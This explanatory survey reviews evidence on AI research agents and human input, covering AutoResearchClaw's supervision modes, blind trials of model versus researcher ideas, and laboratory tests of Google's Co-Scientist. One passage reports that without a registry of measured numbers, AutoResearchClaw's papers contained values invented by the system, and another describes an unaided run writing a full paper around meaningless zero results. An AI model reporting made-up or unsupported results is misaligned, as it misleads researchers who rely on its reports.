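Another kind of test measures whether agents can discover rules they could not have learned from existing science. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five virtual worlds for this purpose, which it describes in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). The worlds resembled chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and systems of cause and effect, but each had about five rules that differed from those on Earth. ARIA has kept the rules secret so that they do not enter future models' training data.

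ARIA's agent system, Albert, had three to six simulated instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to investigate. One agent explored the world, another proposed hypotheses and experiments, a third chose which to pursue, and a fourth carried out the chosen experiment. The cycle continued until Albert submitted a theory or ran out of time.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Newer models did much better overall than those from six months earlier.

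ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not subtract points for false rules, so a theory could score well even if much of it was wrong. Still, the results are hard to explain by memory alone, because the correct answers contradicted ordinary science. The results show that agents can sometimes infer unfamiliar rules from their own experiments, at least when people have built the instruments and made it clear that there are rules to find.

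### Grader, task or model

Differences between models do not easily explain why ScientistTwo succeeded where the agents in the shadow evaluations failed. Both projects used Claude Opus 4.8, although ScientistTwo also used Gemini 3.6 Flash. ScientistTwo also had a much more elaborate scaffold that makes it test several ideas and drop the weak ones, which may help with the failure to backtrack.

The tasks differed more. ScientistTwo started with a published method, working code, a benchmark and a score to beat. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and their judgment failed there. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their agents also performed well when they had a verifier to check whether each change had helped.

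The choice of grader probably explains much of the disagreement about the papers' quality. AI reviewers gave high marks to ScientistTwo's papers and to the agents' studies on alphaXiv, while specialists who knew the question rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations. But the specialists also judged a different kind of work, so these results don't separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the task.

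Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers who developed the methods in the 107 published papers could review ScientistTwo's attempts to improve on them. If they agreed with the AI reviewers, the task would be the more likely explanation. ScientistTwo could also work on the two questions from the shadow evaluations, with the same specialists reviewing its work. This would show how much its scaffold helps when there is no published score to beat.

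## Experiments that vary the amount of human input

One way to test how much a person adds is to run one system on the same topics and change only the human input. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven levels of input this way in *AutoResearchClaw*. This test is more direct than studying the successes and failures of unaided agents, which do not show how much a person would have added. The disclosure forms from Agents4Science can't show this either, because authors chose how much work to leave to the AI.

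### Seven modes on ten topics

AutoResearchClaw can run a research project from start to finish, and it can also pause for human advice. It divides a project into 23 steps. The first eight take a topic, search the literature and develop hypotheses, the next seven cover the experiments and their analysis, and the last eight cover writing and final checks. Three agents debate the hypotheses. One proposes risky ideas, one judges whether they are feasible, and one looks for weaknesses. Another agent combines their views into two to four testable hypotheses. When an experiment fails, the system tries to repair the code. It can then carry on, adjust the experiment, or return to the hypotheses with the failure as new evidence.

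The ten topics were small machine-learning questions, such as how best to scale data or handle classes of unequal size. Each had to be answerable within ten minutes on a single processor core. A script supplied expert comments or approvals at fixed steps that differed between the modes. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

Liu and colleagues calculate acceptance as a share of valid papers, which leaves out runs that produced no usable paper. In the last column below, those runs count as failures.

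| Mode | Steps with human input | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
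| CoPilot | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis, draft, final quality check | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight steps at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 steps | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

CoPilot leads on either count, but its lead over Step-by-Step and Gate-Only shrinks from 37.5 percentage points to 20, or two topics out of ten. Post-Experiment drops from joint second place to the level of Pre-Experiment and Thorough. If every missing paper received the lowest possible quality score of 1, CoPilot would average 6.02 and Step-by-Step 5.19, narrowing the gap between them from about 2.1 points to 0.8.

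Each mode was run only once per topic, so chance matters a great deal. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step were equally good and all the runs were independent, a gap as large as seven against five would occur about two-thirds of the time. If CoPilot and Full-Auto were equally good, a gap as large as seven against two would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The evidence for including some expert input is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing six points of input over three or 23.

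### Advice before and after the experiment

Advice before the experiment mainly made the plans feasible. On one topic, the scripted expert cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system could complete within its budget, and specified suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper with overstated claims, and in Pre-Experiment mode nobody checked the claims afterwards.

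Advice given after the experiment kept the conclusions within what the system had measured, but it could not supply missing measurements. Of the 13 runs that produced no valid paper, 11 stopped at the drafting step, where AutoResearchClaw does not write a paper if it has no usable results. The causes included missing software, datasets that would not load, and designs too large for the budget, all of which arise before this advice begins.

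CoPilot combines the steps of Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment, so the four modes below show what each kind of advice contributed alone and together.

| | No late advice | Late advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No early advice** | Quality 4.03; 2 of 10 accepted | Quality 5.08; 3 of 10 accepted |
| **Early advice** | Quality 4.28; 3 of 10 accepted | Quality 7.27; 7 of 10 accepted |

Early advice alone raised the mean score by 0.25 and late advice alone by 1.05. If the two effects had only added up, CoPilot would have scored 5.33 instead of 7.27 and had four papers accepted instead of seven. The compounding-error model predicts this larger combined gain when two stages are weak, because fixing one helps little while the other still spoils the paper. But CoPilot could also pause at other steps when the system was uncertain, so the extra gain may not come entirely from combining early and late advice.

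A topic on cross-validation shows how the two kinds of advice work together. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the available data and testing it on the rest. The system had to compare several cross-validation methods for use when data are scarce. One of them, leave-one-out, holds back a single example at a time, so it needs many training runs.

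In Full-Auto mode, the system planned to compare eight strategies, and the results showed zero bias and zero variance for all eight. An automatic check warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued and produced a complete manuscript. The zeros were real outputs of the program, so they passed the system's check for fabricated numbers, but the paper could not show which strategy was best.

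In CoPilot mode, the scripted expert told the system to check that the strategies gave different results and that leave-one-out would fit the time limit. The expert later told it to claim only what the logs supported. The system then compared nine procedures, found differences between them, and presented the result as exploratory. The paper scored 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the one the system produced without help.

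The advice to look for differences between strategies addressed exactly the fault in the unaided run. An experienced researcher might well have thought of it in advance. But if whoever wrote the script had already seen the unaided run fail, the advice benefited from hindsight that a supervisor would not normally have.

### What a script leaves out

Liu and colleagues argue that people should concentrate on a few important decisions because approvals at less important steps "add noise without information". Their experiment gives only weak support for this. They report that every mode received the same input at the steps it covered, so Step-by-Step should have received all of CoPilot's scheduled advice plus a series of approvals. A plain approval gives the system nothing new to act on. A tired person might approve something carelessly and miss a later problem, but the input in this experiment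 came from a script. Step-by-Step's lower score seems more likely to be due to chance or a difference in how the modes handled the input.

Full-Auto and Post-Experiment follow the same process until the analysis step, because neither has any human input before then. Full-Auto produced eight valid papers and Post-Experiment six. Nearly all invalid runs failed because of problems with the experiments, which the later human advice is unlikely to have caused, so a difference of two papers between modes may be largely due to chance.

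The number of interventions is also unclear. Liu and colleagues list six for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in their table of results, but give 19 and 29 in the text. A feature called SmartPause, which prompts the user for help when the system seems uncertain, may account for some of the difference. If CoPilot received 19 interventions, its result is weaker evidence that six well-chosen decisions are enough.

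Live researchers might have done better than the script by responding to unexpected results, or worse by giving bad advice or overlooking errors. Liu and colleagues examined 20 papers from the Full-Auto and Step-by-Step modes and found that the abstract came before the title in every one. Sixteen contained the same figure twice, and nine contained notes from the system's internal memory. A person who read each step's output would probably have noticed some of these faults. Because the script took up nobody's time, the experiment also can't show whether the gain in quality would justify an expert's effort.

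Automated scoring adds further uncertainty. The scores for the cross-validation papers came from AutoResearchClaw's own final quality check, one of the six steps at which CoPilot receives advice. In a more independent test, specialists would score the papers without knowing which mode had produced them.

### A smaller gain on 25 topics

Liu and colleagues also compared Full-Auto and CoPilot on 25 topics. Two AI reviewers used a detailed marking scheme to grade the code, its execution and the analysis of the results, but not the finished papers. The analysis counted for half the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto 0.596.

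| System | Overall | Analysis | Execution | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0.419 | 0.261 | 0.442 | 0.712 |
| AIDE-ML | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.415 | 0.958 |
| AutoResearchClaw, Full-Auto | 0.596 | 0.442 | 0.562 | 0.938 |
| AutoResearchClaw, CoPilot | 0.648 | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.968 |

The human input raised the overall score by 0.052, and almost four-fifths of that gain came from better analysis. The input made little difference to whether the code ran. The gain looks much smaller than in the test of complete papers, perhaps partly because advice on drafting could not help much in this test, but the two tests use different scales and can't be compared directly.

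All four entries used the same language model, so the table also shows roughly how much the software matters. Liu and colleagues report that AutoResearchClaw outperformed The AI Scientist by 54.7 per cent, but this compares the guided version of their system with an unguided competitor. The unguided version, Full-Auto, accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, so better software contributed more than the scripted expert did on these topics.

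Repeated runs also improved the autonomous system's results. In a separate test on the original ten topics, Liu and colleagues ran each configuration three times per topic and kept the highest-scoring paper. Full-Auto then produced a paper on every topic, with a mean score of 5.62, but only three passed the acceptance threshold. Selecting the best of three runs closed about half of the gap in mean score between a single Full-Auto run and CoPilot, while adding just one accepted paper. The comparison is approximate because the single-run average covers only eight topics.

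### The registry of measured numbers

Some checks a supervisor might perform can be automated. During each experiment, AutoResearchClaw builds a registry of every value the program produces, including the averages for each condition and the results for individual random seeds. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it, and the system fills the paper's tables directly from the registry's values.

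After the agent writes the draft, another program extracts every number and looks for a match under the relevant experimental condition. The condition matters because a number may be real but belong to a different experiment, as audits of other systems found. The program rejects the document if it cannot match a number in the abstract, experiments or results section. In other sections, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

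Liu and colleagues removed the registry and its checks in one of the three-run tests. The number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but a human audit found that three of the five contained values that appeared in no record of the experiments. Only two passed the audit, compared with all three when the registry was in place. The mean quality score barely changed, from 5.62 to 5.48.

The automated score therefore did not penalise papers with invented results, and a higher acceptance rate hid a loss of accuracy. The registry solves part of this problem consistently and with few resources. The zeros in the cross-validation study show that it can't determine whether an experiment answers the question, so that decision still needs a person or a better automated check.

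### One paper in each mode

Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced PaperClaw in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (June 2026). The system tests one hypothesis at a time and proposes follow-up hypotheses only after a positive result. It can run alone, or a person can question its results, redirect the next experiment and request changes to the paper.

Ye and colleagues used Claude as an LLM judge to compare one completed autonomous paper with one guided paper on a different topic. Their text reports a tie at 7.0 overall, but their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5 and the guided one 7.0. Both papers received 7.0 for soundness and 7.5 for experimental rigour. They differed most in clarity, where the guided paper scored 8.0 and the autonomous one 7.1.

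Another autonomous draft had stopped after a feasibility check, without any measured results, and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human help mainly improves the weakest runs. This is plausible and fits the finding that early advice can prevent infeasible experiments. But they do not report restarting the stalled project with human help, so they have not shown that guidance would have rescued it. The other two papers dealt with different topics, which could also explain the small difference between them.

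The study also illustrates how much scores can differ between judges. Its judge gave AutoResearchClaw's published example papers an average of 4.3, whereas the CoPilot papers averaged 7.27 in AutoResearchClaw's own test. The two sets of papers may not be the same, but the difference is larger than most of the effects of human input in either study.

### Researchers at the controls

An earlier experiment used live researchers and human reviewers. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a person's research idea and carries out the literature review, experiments and writing. In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, a researcher reviews the output after each subtask and either lets the system continue or tells it to try again with written advice, such as to include a missing paper or technique.

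For the autonomous test, the system wrote 15 papers on five questions, using three language models. Ten volunteer PhD students reviewed three papers each and gave an average overall score of 3.8 out of 10. An automated reviewer gave the same papers an average of 6.1, so a study that used only the automated reviewer would have given a much more favorable impression. Schmidgall and colleagues also found that the human scores did not predict the automated ones.

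Each participant in the co-pilot test then produced two papers, one on their own topic and one on a question from the autonomous test. External reviewers gave these papers an average score of 4.38, which was 0.58 points higher than the autonomous papers. On the shared questions, which allow the fairest comparison, the average was 4.5. Both were well below the 5.85 average for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024.

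The improvement was mainly in technical quality, soundness and presentation, while scores for significance and contribution hardly changed. The researchers could correct the work and make it clearer, but their comments apparently did little to make the findings more important. This does not match the hope that people will mainly contribute originality, although these researchers could only send the system back to repeat a subtask, not do the research themselves.

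The researchers who guided the system were less satisfied than its outside readers. The researchers rated the quality of the experiments at 2.38 out of 5 and the system's usefulness at 3.75, compared with 3.2 and 4.3 in the autonomous test with the same main model. Their comments suggest they had difficulty getting the agents to carry out the exact project they had in mind. Outside readers don't know what the researcher originally wanted, so they may find a paper acceptable even if it disappoints the person who directed it.

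The ratings also came from different people, probably very few of them. The averages for each type of topic are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests that only four researchers took part. A difference of 0.58 points between such small groups could easily arise by chance, although Schmidgall and colleagues describe the improvement as significant.

### More help for broader tasks

Experiments with the data-to-paper system provide clearer evidence about when human input matters. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) describe the system in the medical journal *NEJM AI*. It starts with a dataset and a description of it, forms a hypothesis, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts a paper. It can also start from a question a person supplies. Like AutoResearchClaw's registry, it can link each number in the paper to the code that produced it.

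The journal article reports that the autonomous version avoided major errors in about 80 to 90 per cent of cases when the data and goals were simple, but needed human guidance for more complex work. The detailed results are in the preprint, *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024). The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer errors. The experiment is still useful because it varied the breadth of the task while keeping the data and subject nearly constant.

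Ifargan and colleagues asked data-to-paper to reproduce a published study of 967 children who needed a breathing tube during or after surgery. The original researchers had trained several machine-learning models to predict how deep the tube should go and compared them with standard formulas. Nine of data-to-paper's ten autonomous attempts at this full goal contained errors. The error rate fell to between 10 and 20 per cent when the goal required fewer models.

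They then repeated the full task three times in co-pilot mode. A person added two or three one-sentence comments, usually while the system was writing code, and all three papers were accurate. If the comments had made no difference, a split this extreme between guided and unguided attempts would occur only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the benefit is unlikely to be luck. Its size remains uncertain, because three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent.

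The developers provided the comments and judged the papers themselves, and they had the published study to compare the papers with. A researcher with a new question has no published answer to check against and may not recognise a wrong analysis as easily. The result shows that brief corrections can be enough when the person giving them knows what is wrong.

People also influenced the autonomous runs before they started. In pilot runs, Ifargan and colleagues tested wordings of the goals and dataset descriptions and revised those the model misunderstood. Less explicit instructions led to more errors. In a separate test where the system chose its own questions, the researchers restarted one run three times because its question was too similar to earlier ones.

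Narrowing the question reduced errors without any comments during the run, but it produced a less ambitious study. Guidance during the run made it possible to keep the original goal. The system needed more attempts to complete the analysis when the task was broader, so repeated trouble with the code could be a signal to ask a person for help.

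## Blind trials of research ideas from people and models

Experiments with guided systems usually change human input at several stages at once, so they can't show how much of a paper's quality comes from the initial idea. Blind trials of research proposals isolate the hypothesis stage by having reviewers rate written ideas without knowing whether a researcher or a language model came up with them.

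### The 2024 trial

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. All the ideas were about prompting, the design of instructions for language models, because such projects need little computing power. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average.

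They competed against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, the agent retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas. It removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs.

Si and colleagues tried to hide whether each idea came from a person or a model. They matched each human idea with a model idea on the same topic, and all the proposals followed the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. Style may matter less than expected. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), rewriting 200 human product ideas in a model's style did not significantly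 change how online raters scored them.

The trial included a third group of ideas, which Si picked by hand from the agent's output. Reviewers scored every idea from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Researchers' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
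| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both groups of model ideas scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but chance could easily explain that difference.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their ideas during the study, and on average the writers placed them in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on before. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Overall scores rose with excitement and novelty but were barely correlated with feasibility (0.10).

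### From proposal to finished project

A proposal has no results to judge, so the same team had researchers carry out some of the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, without revealing its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers assessed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

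| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. This erased the model's lead, and the human ideas finished slightly ahead. The human lead is uncertain. It is significant on most measures if each review is treated as independent, but several reviews covered the same project. When scores are averaged by project, none of the differences is significant.

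Some of the fall probably reflects luck in the first ratings, since ideas that happen to get generous reviews tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. The model ideas in this study had started 1.17 points ahead on expected effectiveness, but in the full 2024 trial the lead was only 0.38 points, or 0.47 for the ideas Si had picked. Measured from the lead in the full trial, the swing against the model's ideas is still substantial, at 1.0 to 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

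The reviewers' comments help explain that drop. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a model idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. After the experiments, almost all the reviewers considered the measured performance. They also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned when they had only a proposal.

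The model also proposed attractive studies that were hard to carry out. It suggested having native speakers and cultural experts rate a language model's answers, and a reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluations this way from six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the overall result, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the gap.

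Ratings of proposals were also poor predictors of how individual projects were rated after execution. The correlation was mostly weak, and it was negative for excitement about the model's ideas.

### Newer models against published papers

The model in both studies dates from 2024. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, mostly smaller and cheaper, in four areas of computer science. The models could search only papers published up to 2025. Eleven reviewers then compared 96 of their proposals with 96 papers from 2026, on a scale from 0 to 100.

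The proposals scored close to the papers for presentation (58 against 63) but far lower for expected success (50 against 71). They also scored lower for soundness, contribution and feasibility. The earlier study found a similar pattern after the ideas were executed, but here the reviewers saw the weakness before execution.

This comparison puts the models at a greater disadvantage than the 2024 trial did. Researchers had already tested the ideas in the papers, and they seldom publish methods that fail, whereas nobody had tested the proposals. The blinding was also weaker. Reviewers labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 per cent of the papers, so their opinion of AI may have affected the scores.

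Zhong and colleagues also measured how often more than 90,000 proposals matched the problems, motivations, approaches and research plans of the 2026 papers. On average, the proposals matched the papers only 18 per cent as often as the papers matched one another. The figures only partly support Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that models find the right directions but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received topics in machine-learning systems, its proposals matched 1.8 per cent of the papers on the problem and 0.1 per cent on the approach. The papers matched one another 28 per cent of the time on the problem and 4 per cent on the approach, so the model was far behind on problems too.

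Assigning topics, a light form of guidance, made the proposals more varied but not much closer to human work. For Qwen3.8-27B in the same field, assigned topics raised the idea variety score from 32 to 74 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the human papers. The idea match rose only from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for the human papers.

The software built around a model, called a scaffold, can also change the quality of its ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between ideas from different AI systems. A scaffold called AI-Researcher raised DeepSeek V3.2 from 1,100 to 1,277 points on a chess-style rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of direct comparisons with the model alone. The other four scaffolds built on the same model scored lower than the model alone.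 The trial included no human ideas, so it ranks the systems only against one another.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Bisht and colleagues argue that preference training narrows what models propose. As part of that argument, they tested whether asking several models produces more variety. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI two tasks for each of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers. In the first task, the model received a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. This task has a definite answer, so the outputs should be similar. In the second, the model read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses that would extend it. Each model did each task ten times per paper.

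A separate program converted every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A similarity of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Changing provider added little variety to new hypotheses. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different providers. In biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

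Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly distinct items a set contains. For ten hypotheses, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 10 if all are completely different. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. In biology, the corresponding scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

The test had no human comparison group, and ten researchers who had just read the same paper might also propose similar extensions. *IdeaTaste* does include human work, and none of its sets of model proposals was as varied as the human papers. One set came close, at 84.6 per cent against 85.0, but the method favours the models because a paper among 5,188 others is more likely to have a close neighbour than a proposal among 300.

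Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 models the research questions from recent preprints and had 6,749 of the preprints' authors rate the resulting hypotheses. Models that answer directly produced very similar hypotheses, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, differed more from one another and from people. All the models were less likely than the researchers to propose that an effect does not exist.

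Convergence is a problem when a laboratory relies on having many ideas. If each of ten ideas has a 10 per cent chance of working and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65 per cent, but it is only 10 per cent if all ten are really the same idea. Convergence does not show whether a particular idea is good. Several models may suggest the same hypothesis because it is the obvious next step, and it may well be correct.

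### Who should choose?

The ideas Si picked by hand provide the most direct evidence on human selection. Si picked the same idea as the model's ranking in 17 of 49 cases. Those 17 count equally in both groups, so the difference in overall score comes entirely from the other 32, where Si's choices scored about 0.75 points higher. If these scores varied as much as the rest, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 per cent of the time.

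This is a useful gain for the time one person spent reading, but that person had also designed the study and knew what the reviewers would be asked. The execution study reports all the model's ideas as one group, so it can't show whether the hand-picked ones led to better projects.

Working with a model throughout has shown less benefit. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page proposals from 35 student teams that worked either with generative AI or only with other people. Human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. A week of revision raised scores by 0.18 points, with no significant difference between the groups. But the two kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, and no model worked alone, so the study can't show how much the students improved on the model's ideas.

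GPT-4.1, used as a judge, did score the AI-assisted proposals significantly higher. Models may favour AI-assisted work, but the difference between GPT-4.1's preference and the human reviewers' could be due to chance.

There is stronger evidence against letting an untrained LLM judge choose ideas. In the 2024 trial, the best judge told good ideas from bad ones 53 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the human reviewers. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that a judge rated more novel were less likely to match later papers. The best judge in *Ideation Arena* agreed with experts on overall quality 73 per cent of the time, but judges had particular trouble assessing feasibility.

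Training AI judges on scientists' ratings helps them agree with scientists. Bao and colleagues found that the ratings of off-the-shelf judges correlated only weakly with those of scientists, at 0.35 or less. They then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it agreed with the scientist about which of two biology hypotheses was more novel 69 per cent of the time. A laboratory could use such a model to shorten a long list of ideas, though the model would also copy the scientists' biases. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered them less novel.

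Letting a model generate ideas therefore seems reasonable when people can discard most of them with little effort. The finished projects show that a model's most exciting proposals can disappoint after a hundred hours of work, though they don't establish that researchers' ideas are better. Letting a model choose which ideas to pursue is riskier. Some risk would remain even if the model agreed perfectly with experts, because the experts overrated the model's ideas in 2024. A small pilot experiment would give either a human or a model judge information that a proposal can't provide.

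## Co-scientist hypotheses tested in the laboratory

A laboratory test can show whether an idea works, while reviewers of a written proposal can only guess. Several hypotheses from biomedical co-scientist systems have passed such tests. *Nature* published papers on two of these systems, Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, in May 2026. *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method* (Moran, 2026) presented them as real-world demonstrations of how autonomous agents could disrupt biomedical research. In both projects, however, scientists chose the problem and did the bench work.

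### How Google's Co-Scientist develops a hypothesis

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist types in a research goal, along with any constraints, papers or ideas of their own. The system turns the goal into criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, for judging hypotheses.

A generation agent searches the web for papers and proposes hypotheses. It also simulates debates in which experts criticise an idea to improve it. A reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis, first quickly and then against the literature. Its most thorough review breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one separately, so the system can repair a hypothesis with a minor error and discard one whose central assumption is wrong.

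The hypotheses also compete in a tournament, where a language model compares them in pairs. Each starts with 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for their rankings. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula for the probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91 per cent of comparisons. The system compares highly rated hypotheses through a debate of several turns, but gives lower-rated ones a single quick comparison to save computing power.

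An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The new versions compete with the originals, so a bad revision can't displace a better original. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Scientists can also review hypotheses or enter their own in the tournament.

The ratings measure how often the system's own judge prefers a hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on difficult multiple-choice science questions and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. The top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. Specialists also ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 open research problems, which are harder to check. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so this is very weak evidence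 that the specialists preferred it.

The tournament also provides a rough comparison of guided and unguided work. Specialists gave their best guesses for 15 problems, and Co-Scientist tried to improve those guesses. The improved versions eventually earned higher ratings than the hypotheses the system had developed alone. This suggests that a human starting point helps, but the ratings came from the system's own judge, and Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

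### Leukaemia and liver fibrosis

The first laboratory tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might also work against it. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, mainly for their likely effects on several processes that drive the disease. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, with an IC50 (the concentration that halves the measured activity) as low as 7 nanomolar.

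Some evidence already supported these five drugs. The experts then tested the three highest-ranked candidates that nobody had studied against this leukaemia. Only KIRA6 worked. It inhibited three types of leukaemia cell, but its IC50 ranged from 13 to 817 nanomolar. Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel, because researchers had already targeted the same protein in this cancer with other compounds.

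The liver study looked for treatments for fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to liver failure. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. Experts chose three of its 15 top-ranked hypotheses, and researchers tested drugs aimed at those targets on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Drugs for two of the three targets significantly reduced the scarring activity without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs is already approved for another condition.

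| Test | Candidates the experts saw | Chosen for testing | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis | 15 hypotheses | 3 targets | 2 |

The liver experiment included untreated organoids and organoids that had received only a substance that causes scarring. These controls show that the drugs had an effect. To measure what the experts' choices contributed, the experiment would also have needed to test drugs that the experts had rejected.

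In the first leukaemia test, for example, 60 per cent of the experts' choices worked. If 60 per cent of the other 25 candidates would also have worked, the experts' selection added nothing. If only two of the 25 would have worked, the success rate for the whole list was 17 per cent, and the experts more than tripled it. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

Testing a random sample of the rejected drugs would show how much the selection helped. Testing a third group of drugs, chosen by oncologists who had not seen the system's list, would show whether Co-Scientist had improved on expert judgment. The preprint reports neither comparison. Both would be feasible for simple cell tests, but much more expensive for animal studies or clinical trials.

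In a separate part of the project, an expert caught implausible proposals from the system for repurposing cancer drugs and removed them before six oncologists reviewed the rest. One example was pamidronate. Patients with bone metastases seem to do better on it, but mainly because it prevents fractures and other bone problems, not because it attacks the tumour. The oncologists gave high marks to 78 proposals, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may partly explain those marks.

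They also call the cell tests preliminary. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may fail in a patient because it doesn't reach the cancer cells or is too toxic at the dose needed.

### An answer that was partly in print

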